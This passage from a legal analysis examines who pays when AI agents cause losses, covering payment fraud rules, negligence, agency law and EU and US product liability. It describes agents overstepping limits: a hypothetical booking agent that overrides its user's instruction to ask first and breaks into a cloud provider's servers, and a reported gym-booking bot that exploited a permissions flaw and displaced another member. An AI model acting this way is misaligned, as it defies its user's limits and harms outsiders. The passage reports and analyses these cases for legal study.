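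A business would find it harder to recover its loss under Article 4A. If the agent signs in with the firm's login and passes the agreed security checks, the bank can treat the payment as the firm's own, whether or not anyone authorised it. The firm would struggle to prove that the fraud did not come through its own systems, because it had given the agent access. It might do better by challenging the bank's security procedure. Judges assessing the procedure consider what the bank knew about the customer, and a bank that knows software is submitting the payments may need a check designed for that. Dual control, which requires two users to approve a payment, adds little protection if the same agent holds both logins.

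The British rule could, oddly, leave a firm better off if an employee carelessly approved a fraudulent payment than if no human reviewed it. The rule protects customers whom a fraudster deceived into authorising a payment. If the bookkeeper read the forged email and clicked "allow", the firm would have a good claim, assuming it was small enough to qualify. If the agent paid under automatic approval, no person would have been deceived, and it is unclear whether the rule would apply.

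Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, notes that the autonomy of AI agents challenges laws built around human decision-makers. The British government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*.

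The card networks have so far done more to identify agents than to decide who pays for their mistakes. Visa, Mastercard and American Express have launched frameworks for agent payments, but Suresh, who leads work on agent payments at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that responsibility for a disputed loss remains largely undecided. Visa's protocol authenticates agents to merchants. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction.

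GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identifiers for companies, believes that existing law can allocate liability and that the main gap is reliable proof of what the user delegated. It stands to benefit from that view, but better records would help. A mandate that allowed payments only to the printer's known account would have stopped the fraudulent payment. However, if the agent had entered the fraudster's account number in the mandate and the bookkeeper had signed it, the mandate would be strong evidence against the firm.

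Proof of authorisation also doesn't help when the agent asks for the wrong thing. *RAILS* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The authorisation is valid and the merchant is honest, so no payment system would detect a problem. An IMF note separates forming an intention from authorising a payment and settling it. Payment law mostly deals with authorisation and settlement, but an agent can go wrong earlier, when it turns an instruction into a purchase.

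Goodwin therefore expects the real legal risk to lie between users and the platforms whose agents pay for them. OpenAI's terms refer users to their bank after a payment error, but the bank may owe nothing to a customer who handed over their login. The customer would then have to claim against the agent developer, whose contract caps its liability. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a principle that would make the provider responsible when its agent acts outside its authorised scope, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. The developer would then bear most of the bookkeeper's loss if paying a new account counted as outside the agent's scope. However, the principle does not follow from the paper's economic model.

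### Where agents differ from banks

IMDA's expert group listed sector-specific liability rules among the measures worth studying. Payments would be the easiest place to start, because the loss is a known sum. A refund can restore the exact amount, whereas PocketOS and its customers would have had to argue about what two days without booking records had cost them. Banks also log the amount, account and time of each payment, and often the device. The judges in Patco's case could compare the risk scores of the thefts with those of earlier payments, but nobody can reconstruct as reliably why an agent chose an action.

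Payments can sometimes be reversed. Patco's bank blocked or recovered about two fifths of the stolen money, but no one can take back the contents of a leaked inbox. The British split also relies on a second regulated firm that receives the transfer. When an agent deletes a database, no one receives anything, so a rule for agents would need a different reason for making another company contribute.

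Banks can usually afford these refunds. At most of the British firms that Frontier examined, refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, although at one firm the increase was 2.6%. Banks can spread the losses over millions of payments, and regulators supervise their finances. A large agent developer could probably spread small losses in the same way, but the volunteers behind an open-source agent could not. Ashurst asks whether a company whose agent starts payments directly from bank accounts needs authorisation as a payment firm in Britain and the EU. If it does, regulators would supervise its payments but not the files its agent deletes or the emails its agent sends.

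## How negligence law would divide an agent loss

Payment law sets each party's share of many losses in advance. No such rule covers most other harm that an agent does to outsiders, so negligence law would usually determine who pays. IMDA's expert group worked through how such a claim might go, using a hypothetical user called Alice.

### Alice's midnight booking

Company Y sells a personal assistant that operates a web browser for its users. Y built the assistant on one company's model and another company's tool for clicking and typing. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and make users responsible for what it does.

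Alice keeps her name, phone number and credit card details in an online document and gives the agent a link to it. The card has a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as making a purchase. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

At midnight the agent can't open the document because Z, the cloud company that hosts it, is unexpectedly down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get it. It had written in its reasoning that this was a high-impact action requiring Alice's permission, but that she would be asleep and the class might fill up. The break-in prolongs Z's outage and exposes other customers' documents, and criminals use some of the leaked details for identity theft. Z and the other customers want compensation.

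### Who owed a duty of care

The group generally agreed that each party in the chain could foresee that its carelessness might harm Z or others. Proximity, a close enough relationship between claimant and defendant, was harder to establish. Y had never dealt with Z's other customers, and a duty to them could soon become a duty to everyone whose data an agent might reach. But companies release agents for large-scale use and are expected to fix the agents' security flaws. Some members also thought that the more control a company has over an agent, the more it should consider potential victims.

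Z probably has a better case on proximity than its customers, because the agent was using Z's service on Alice's behalf. English and American courts are often reluctant to find a duty of care when the claimant has lost only money, and most of what Z and the identity theft victims lost was money. Singapore courts apply the same duty test to every kind of loss.

The group thought Y's disclaimer might narrow its duty of care or prevent one from arising. That is more plausible for Alice, who agreed to the terms, than for Z's customers, who never saw them. Y might also try to recover from Alice whatever it has to pay Z, using its clause on user responsibility. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a consumer has to honour such an indemnity only if it is reasonable.

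### What each party should have done

To judge breach, the group listed reasonable precautions for each party, based on what that party controlled.

| Party | Precautions the group considered | Main difficulty for a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts; disclose the gaps that remain | It can't anticipate every use of a general model |
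| Tooling provider | Supply a tool that works; possibly block websites known to be harmful | The tool did exactly what the model requested |
| System provider (Y) | Test for ignored instructions and illegal acts; add safeguards if the results are poor; provide features for human oversight | Nobody has settled how many safeguards are enough |
| User (Alice) | Tell the agent when to ask; watch it work | Constant watching defeats the purpose of delegating |

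The tooling provider has the best defence of the three companies, unless the agent went through a website that the provider could easily have blocked.

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the model developer. Some thought it should guard only against general risks and leave specific ones to companies closer to the eventual use. Others thought it should do more because it has the most control over the model. Disclosure could settle part of this disagreement in a given case. The group thought a developer might disclose, among other figures, how often its model asks for confirmation. If the developer knows that its model often skips this step and doesn't tell Y, Y can't make up for the weakness, and the developer looks careless. If it tells Y and Y sells the agent unchanged, most of the blame moves to Y.

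Y is probably the most exposed to liability, since it chose the tools, decided how much the agent could do alone and designed the approval features. Alice had to type her safeguard into every task. If Y's product couldn't save the safeguard as a lasting setting, or relied on the model to follow it, a claimant could argue that Y should have enforced it in ordinary software. Y's warning about unexpected actions gives it little protection, because the warning didn't identify any specific risk for Alice to guard against. But the group acknowledged that makers of general-purpose agents find it hard to say which specific risks to mention.

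The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because Y marketed its agent to the general public and a separate standard for every level of skill would be unwieldy. Courts could still expect more of an expert, just as they distinguish between executive and non-executive directors. Alice did well by this standard. She used a card with a limit, stated a clear rule and repeated it each time. Having to stay up until midnight to watch the agent would have defeated the purpose of using it to book the class.

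The standard of reasonable care will also change. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects that claimants will have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the norms for each are still forming. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, an American law firm, says courts may later find it negligent to run an agent with as little oversight as companies now accept.

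### Whether better care would have prevented the loss

Z must also show that the carelessness caused its loss. This is easiest against Y, because a check that held high-impact actions until Alice replied would probably have stopped the break-in, provided the software detected what the agent was doing. It is harder against the model developer, because Z would have to show that better training would have changed this particular action, and the same model can act differently on the next run. A block on harmful websites could have prevented the loss only if the agent had used such a site.

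The agent's reasoning suggests that it understood Alice's instruction and overrode it. If so, better wording would not have prevented the loss, and a court could not hold her responsible even if it found her wording careless. Z's customers whose details have leaked in several breaches may also be unable to prove that an identity thief got them from this one.

### Whether an unpredictable act can be foreseeable

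A careless defendant does not have to pay for a loss it caused if the loss was too remote, meaning that a reasonable person could not have foreseen that type of loss at the time of the carelessness. The defendant can still be liable if the way the loss happened was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963 that Singapore's courts follow, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy was badly burned. He could recover damages because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

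One view in the group was that agents are unpredictable mostly in how they cause a loss. A company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that it will steal from other people's accounts, but can foresee that it will lose people money. On this view, existing law can deal with many strange acts by agents.

The weakness is that the result depends on how broadly a court describes the loss. Almost any agent could foreseeably cause "financial loss", but it is much harder to foresee that a booking assistant would cause it by breaking into a cloud company. The group thought the break-in was arguably an abnormal escalation from everyday tasks.

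Other members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen and accepted that risk. Taken literally, this would mean that no harm was ever too remote. It would also count against Alice as much as against Y, since Y's terms had warned her. The group recognised that a claimant would still need to identify a type of harm, so evidence that agents have done something similar before is much more useful than a general belief that they are unpredictable.

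### The gym in Melbourne

A case much like Alice's allegedly happened in April 2026, while IMDA's group was still meeting. The earliest account is Andrew Bird's post on his company's website, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. Bird had built a bot with Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. The bot discovered that the booking software did not properly check users' permissions. It could book classes months before they opened and cancel other members' reservations, though Bird did not write that it had cancelled any.

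That detail came out in August through ABC News in Australia. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of the BBC's coverage, reports that the bot first told Bird it had got round the booking rules. He then wondered whether it could move him up a waiting list. The bot replied that it had tested the flaw on the person in first place and that Bird had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to reverse the change, which it could not do, and then asked it to write a report alerting the gym's owners. The BBC says the other member lost a booking, but the bot's message suggests it was a place on the waiting list, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) records.

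The story rests mainly on Bird and the bot's messages. Bird has since deleted the post and declined a BBC interview, so the story remains an allegation.

If the account is right, Bird took less care than Alice. He is a technologist who had set up the assistant himself with OpenClaw, so a court would be unlikely to judge him as a non-technical user. When he mentioned the waiting list, he knew that the bot had already bypassed the gym's rules. A person on a waiting list usually moves up only if someone else leaves, though Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place. The supplier of the booking software would probably share the blame, because checking whether a customer may cancel someone else's booking is a basic precaution. Z, by contrast, had taken industry-standard security measures, so a court is unlikely to reduce its compensation for contributory fault.

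The displaced gym member would probably recover nothing, since a place on a Pilates waiting list is worth very little. But the case could help later claimants prove foreseeability. The BBC also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their agents attacked private companies during tests. A developer that releases an agent after these disclosures would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. A developer that released one a year earlier would have a better argument, because courts ask what it could have foreseen at the time.

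### What a click on "approve" changes

Alice never saw an approval prompt, but suppose Y's agent had woken her at midnight with one and she had tapped "approve" without reading it. No court appears to have decided how such a click would affect a claim over an AI agent, so the answer has to come from older rules.

A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation and free the person who was careless first from liability. Courts usually require the later act to be deliberate and informed, or so unreasonable that nobody would expect it. Ordinary carelessness rarely breaks the chain, especially when the first party should have expected it. If Alice had read a prompt to "break into Z's servers" and approved it, she would be the main wrongdoer. If she had approved a clear request after only skimming it, she would have been careless, but Y could still be liable. If the prompt had asked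 only for permission to "retrieve document", she might not have been careless.

The effect of a careless click also depends on who is suing. Alice's carelessness would not reduce Z's compensation, because contributory fault covers only the claimant's own conduct, but it would give Z another person to sue. If Alice had suffered the loss, her carelessness would reduce what she could recover from Y.

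In some states, a user who is partly to blame for a loss could recover nothing. Suppose an agent destroys $40,000 worth of a user's data, no contract cap applies, and a court finds the user 60% to blame for approving the deletion. The user would recover $16,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars claims by anyone more than half to blame. In Maryland, even a 5% share of the blame would normally defeat the claim.

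In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer than 14% of clearly dangerous commands. A vendor that knows this can hardly argue that a user's careless approval was unexpected, so the approval is unlikely to break the chain of causation. A claimant could also argue that the vendor was negligent to rely on user review as the main safeguard. Courts consider what a company ought to have known as well as what it knew, so a vendor could not avoid this argument by never running its own study.

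The vendor could still argue contributory fault. Courts judge a claimant by what a reasonable person would do, and a common habit, such as speeding, can still be careless. This argument is weaker for the 200th prompt of the day than for a single clear warning. Anthropic could also point out that it responded to its findings by making a classifier the default, as a careful company might. The experiment is more damaging to a vendor that has read the results and still relies on users alone.

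### How far agency law reaches

Alice is liable in negligence only if she was careless, but agency law could make her liable even if she wasn't. It holds one person (the principal) responsible for certain acts that another does on their behalf. IMDA's group considered agency law only briefly. AI systems are not legal persons, so Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether the person or company behind an AI agent authorised what it did.

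A user can authorise an agent's act explicitly, through an instruction or setting, or by implication, for instance by repeatedly letting the agent do that kind of task. Alice authorised a booking and told the agent to ask before anything high-impact, so she did not authorise a break-in. She could still become responsible by ratifying it, which means knowingly accepting the benefit of an unauthorised act. If she found out the next morning how the agent had got her place and went to the class anyway, Z could argue that she had ratified the break-in. Bird's attempt to reverse the change would count against ratification.

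An agent can also have apparent authority, when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. This could bind a user to an unwanted purchase from a shop. It wouldn't help Z, which had not relied on any such belief.

Companies that offer an AI system to their own customers have less room to deny responsibility. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case is good evidence that a deployer can't blame its software, but it does not bind other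 courts and offers little guidance on a private user whose agent defies an instruction.

Noam Kolt, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, would ask who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it. Both considerations favour placing Alice's loss on Y or the model developer, since she could do little more to prevent it and probably couldn't afford to compensate Z. A bank that deploys an agent for its own business may be able both to prevent the harm and to pay for it. The test is less clear for OpenClaw, whose volunteers can change the software's defaults but could not pay for large losses. It is also a proposal about who should be liable, whereas existing agency law depends mainly on authority and control.

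American courts have begun to rule on related questions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied AI screening tools, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. That theory could make vendors directly liable for work their customers hand over to them.

In March 2026 the same court ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its Comet shopping agent from using Amazon customers' accounts while Amazon's lawsuit continued. Customers had allowed Comet to log in, but Amazon had not. The judge found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a user's permission won't protect an agent developer from a claim by the company whose system the agent enters.

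Z could not simply copy Amazon's claim, because the federal law covers intentional access. Perplexity intended its agent to log in to Amazon, but nobody intended Alice's agent to break into Z. IMDA's group saw this as a general problem. Courts can treat an agent's act as carrying out a person's intention when the agent follows that person's instruction, but there may be no human intention behind the act when the agent defies an instruction.

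### Losses that span several vendors

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Y could therefore not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on the break-in alone, and neither could Alice, as a user. But the law does not itself make anyone liable, and both could still argue that they had taken reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

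In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer. In some newer systems, a coordinating agent splits up a task and passes the parts to other companies' agents, which it selects as it goes. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent asked one company's agent to read invoices and another's to make payments. The first misread an account number, and the second paid it without checking. No person chose that combination of agents, and each company could say that its agent had worked as intended. Srinivasan points out that AB 316 does not divide the loss between them.

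Ordinary negligence law fills part of this gap. None of the three companies could defend itself by blaming the AI, and if a California court found several of them liable, it could hold them jointly liable for the firm's whole financial loss. The firm's more serious problem is proving that at least one company was careless, because agents often keep no record of what they pass to each other.

Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity so that claimants could trace it to a company. One of her proposals for dividing the loss is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible. That seems sensible where the developer's software chose the other agents, but less so where the user connected them.

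### Proving who was careless

Claimants who can't see how an agent works have to rely on what others recorded or will hand over. In Alice's case, they could use a log of the agent's actions to show that she gave the instruction, that Z's service was down and that the agent then entered Z's servers without asking her, even if the log didn't explain why. But Y or the model developer would probably hold that log, and Z's customers would need a court's help to get it.

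The code is harder to obtain and interpret. Developers treat it as a trade secret, and a claimant would have to pay experts to examine it. Even full access would not settle whether the model developer had been careless, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data. There is no agreement on how many examples proper training requires, and it is hard to check that people labelled them correctly. Some members of the group therefore doubted that a claimant could identify what had gone wrong.

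The agent's written reasoning in Alice's case is weak evidence of why the agent acted, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", even though it describes the rule and the decision to break it. But if the agent wrote that it was about to break into Z's servers, Y's software could have detected the text and stopped the agent. Z could therefore use the text to show that Y missed a warning, even if it doesn't accurately explain the agent's behaviour.

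Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, argues that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same reasoning might work for an agent that breaks into a server. However, a court can infer fault this way only if the accident is one that doesn't normally happen when people take care. IMDA's group thought that every company in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care and the agent might still have broken in. If so, the break-in is weak evidence of negligence, and Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

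Most of the group thought the common law could handle many agent cases by adapting gradually, as it has with earlier technology. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades because the programmer had not known of any such mistake when writing the program. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an obvious error. That test seems easier to apply to agents, because their programmers may never have considered the choice the agent made, but it leaves businesses less sure which contracts will stand.

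Supporters of this gradual approach also noted that courts already deal with complicated evidence and shared blame. Judges in the data breach suits, for instance, made companies hand over their internal investigations. Other members thought claims involving AI would be much harder to prove than those involving earlier technologies. Both views can be right, depending on the size of the claim. Z's loss might be large enough to justify hiring lawyers and technical experts, while a customer who lost $2,000 to identity theft could not justify the cost of suing alone.

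The group suggested simpler procedures for small disputes, duties to keep records, and legal presumptions in the claimant's favour. A presumption of fault would require Y to show that it had tested the agent and added suitable safeguards. Y should already have those records, which a customer of Z would have to sue to see.

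## How strict and product liability would divide it

A presumption of fault would still let Company Y escape liability by proving it had been careful. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so an agent's victims could be compensated even when every company took precautions. The EU's main rules of this kind are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction has since changed this to after 8 December.

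Agents already on sale may stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An update brings an older agent under the new rules only if the update is a "substantial modification". Roughly, this means that it changes what the product does in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. Switching to a much more capable model might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

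### Agents, models and tools as products

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent does too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent, and points out that the directive makes the brand owner liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

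A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built into the product or agreed to have connected to it. The component's maker is liable too, unless the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. So if an agent developer builds on another company's defective model, an injured consumer can sue either company or both.

Tools are harder to classify. A web search tool that comes with the agent is clearly a component. A server that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol probably isn't the agent developer's responsibility, because a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or recommending certain brands. But if the developer presents another company's tool as part of its product, it is liable for that tool's defects. A vendor that advertises its agent as working with hundreds of connectors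 may therefore take on more liability than one that only supports the protocol.

The consumer could still sue the tool provider directly if the tool is a product. The directive covers software supplied as a service but not services as such, and courts will have to decide whether a payment or hosting company's tool counts as software or as a service.

### When an agent counts as defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that wipes a disk while booking a class may well be defective in this sense, but one that only fails to book the class is not.

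Courts have to consider how people can be expected to use a product, including predictable misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a machine operator who stops concentrating, which closely resembles a user who stops paying attention to approval prompts. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a developer could hardly claim that its agent was safe as long as users read every prompt. Warnings also do not make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens any defence based on a general statement that agents may take unexpected actions.

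The directive's introduction also states that a manufacturer whose product is designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This statement, which taken literally would make developers liable for almost any unexpected harm, only guides how courts read the binding articles, and those still require a defect. If an agent wrongly deletes files once in a million tasks, a court has to decide whether the public can expect better, and it may consider much the same tests and safeguards as in a negligence case.

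A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. This defence covers only undiscoverable defects, so it should not work for prompt injection, which researchers understand well but can't reliably prevent. Member states can remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under the developer's control.

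### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets much more help than in an ordinary negligence case. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs or tests of how often it deletes files outside its task. The court can also require the developer to present this evidence in an easily understood form. It must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

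Courts presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The European Parliament and Council give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that was told to empty the downloads folder and emptied the photo folder instead comes close to that. An agent that deleted old photos after its user asked it to "free up some space" is harder to classify. When a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, courts also presume that the defect caused the damage.

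Another presumption seems written with AI in mind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to explain. Developers can rebut all these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the complexity presumption easier to use, according to Reed Smith, though it is unclear whether the directive allows such wording.

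### Dividing the loss

Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly liable to the victim, and an outsider's wrongdoing does not reduce what they owe. If a malicious web page tricks a defective agent into deleting a family's files, the developer can't deduct the attacker's share. This helps the family because nobody is likely to find the attacker.

Victims' own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation, for instance if they carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A user's careless click on "approve" might therefore reduce what they recover, but it could also count as predictable use that the agent should have been designed for.

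Neither a contract nor a national law can limit or exclude liability to the victim under the directive, so Anthropic's cap of six months' fees or €100 for European consumers would not apply to such a claim. The companies can still divide the loss among themselves by contract, and a small software company can get the manufacturer that uses its component to agree not to pursue it for the cost.

### A family's photos and a company's database

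Suppose a parent asks an agent to tidy a laptop, and it deletes twelve years of family photos. A recovery firm charges €900 to restore them. If the agent was defective, the parent can claim the €900, or €675 if a court reduces the award by a quarter because the parent ignored advice to keep backups. If a free backup exists, there is normally no financial loss to compensate. If the photos cannot be recovered, compensation for the distress depends on national law, and the family may receive little.

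Suppose the agent wipes a company's order database, causing the $100,000 loss from the earlier liability cap example. The company can't recover anything under the directive, however defective the agent was, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes. The company can claim only under its contract, which limits recovery to $2,400. PocketOS would have been in the same position in Europe.

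The exclusion also affects individuals, because data they use partly for work is not covered, although physical property used partly for work is. If an agent deletes a self-employed translator's only folder of documents, the translator can't claim for it, even if some of the files were also for private use. If a defective agent physically ruins the translator's laptop, which the family also uses, the laptop is covered. The European Parliament and Council excluded mixed-use data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. This is an understandable way to limit costs, but it has little to do with who could have prevented the loss.

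| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photos deleted | Yes | Private data |
| Laptop used for work and at home ruined | Yes | Property not used only for work |
| Freelancer's client files deleted | No | Data used professionally |
| Company's database deleted | No | Company claimant and professional data |
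| Consumer's savings sent to a fraudster | No | Purely financial loss |
| Private inbox published | No | Privacy harm; data protection law may apply |

A purely financial loss is one that does not result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Wages lost because of an injury are recoverable, but money an agent sends to a fraudster is not, even if it belonged to a consumer. The bookkeeper's firm would lose its claim on two grounds. Nobody in Alice's case would recover much either, because Z is a company and its customers suffered leaked data and identity theft. The directive therefore covers relatively few of the losses agents have caused. Victims can still use contract, negligence or data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

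The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by companies, but withdrew it in early 2025. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that one Green member told them, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a little misleading, because an agent that injures someone already comes under the same directive as the charger. The gap is mostly in liability for lost money and business data.

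### Progress in the member states

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

Slovakia has now finished transposing the EU Product Liability Directive, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). From 9 December, German consumers will be able to claim for lost data, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In late November, Austria and Bulgaria had not yet sent their bills to parliament, Poland was still consulting on its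 draft, and the Czech and Romanian measures were not yet law.

These delays could affect claimants because a directive binds governments, not private companies, so a consumer in a country with no new law can't sue an agent developer directly under it. Judges must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to interpret it as treating software as a product. Bulgaria's draft would address this by applying retroactively if parliament passes it after the deadline.

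### American product liability

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and there is no general rule that software is a product. An influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute defines products as tangible goods, but includes other things when people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have long distinguished a product from the ideas it contains. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that readers poisoned by mushrooms could not bring a product liability claim against the publisher of the guidebook they had relied on, but suggested that the result might be different for software that fails to do its job.

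AI companies have begun to face product liability claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging defective design and failure to warn.

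The judge's distinction should favour people harmed by agents. A chatbot company can argue that its product's words are speech, but an agent that deletes a file is hard to describe as expressing an idea.

In a design-defect claim, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A user whose agent erased a disk could point to a version that moves deleted files to a recycle bin. This is easier than proving that the company should have trained its model differently, because a recycle bin costs little to add and many programs already have one. A failure-to-warn claim would be harder, since agent vendors warn users about almost everything. It might succeed if the vendor knew of a specific danger, such as the agent's tendency to ignore instructions to ask before acting, and gave only a general warning.

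Under the American economic loss rule, product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses, which the parties are expected to deal with by contract. The bookkeeper's firm's claim would therefore probably fail in the United States too. A business might recover damages for deleted data if a court treats the data as damaged property, but American courts, mainly in insurance cases, have disagreed about whether it is. A business that overcame this problem might be better off than a European one, because American product liability claims are not restricted to natural persons.

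Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to avoid this liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the systems work and where they fail. Unless they pass, both bills lapse when Congress ends its term in January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so his bill would need a new Democratic sponsor if reintroduced.

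California's AB 316 removes one defence but does not make AI a product. A 2025 Rhode Island bill went much further. It would have made AI developers liable, without proof of fault, for some injuries to people not using the system, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a legal wrong. That would fit Z's claim over Alice's agent well, but the bill did not pass that year. American claimants therefore still depend mainly on how judges in each state apply older rules.

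### Shared liability and a first payer

Singapore's product liability laws do not cover losses caused by AI, so IMDA's group had no existing scheme to build on when considering strict liability. It started with the idea that a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, would be jointly liable and then divide the loss according to how much control each had. Its examples did not include tool providers. Leaving them out seems reasonable when a tool only carries out valid requests, but less so when the provider could easily have made an action reversible.

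Dividing the loss could take years of technical argument, so the group suggested naming one company to pay the victim first and recover from the others later. The law could choose that company for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm. Britain's rule for payment scams also makes one company pay first, but it then splits the loss equally, which is much quicker than arguing about how much control each company had.

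The first payer might also be unable to recover what it is owed. Suppose Company Y pays Z $100,000, and a court holds the model developer responsible for 40%. Y should get back $40,000. But if its contract with the model developer caps claims at one year's fees, which are $15,000, and the cap applies to this claim, Y gets only $15,000 and bears the other $85,000. A first-payer law would have to override such caps, or the loss would stay with whichever company had less bargaining power.

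The group also considered ways to narrow strict liability. It could apply only to high-risk uses or only to products sold to consumers. A law could also cap the compensation, or limit how far along the chain of consequences a company must pay. With a limit of one step, Y might owe compensation to Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not to Z's customers. This limit would make the cost more predictable, but it would exclude the people least able to protect themselves.

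Limiting liability to consumer products has a similar problem if the limit depends on who bought the agent. An outsider whose data leaks is equally helpless whether the agent belonged to Alice or to a bank. The EU's rule instead depends on who suffers the loss, so a private person can claim for covered damage even when a business was using the agent.

Reversing the burden of proof would change less than strict liability would, because a company could still avoid liability by proving it had been careful. The EU's presumptions reverse the burden only partly, since the claimant must first show that a defect is likely.

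### Objections and replies

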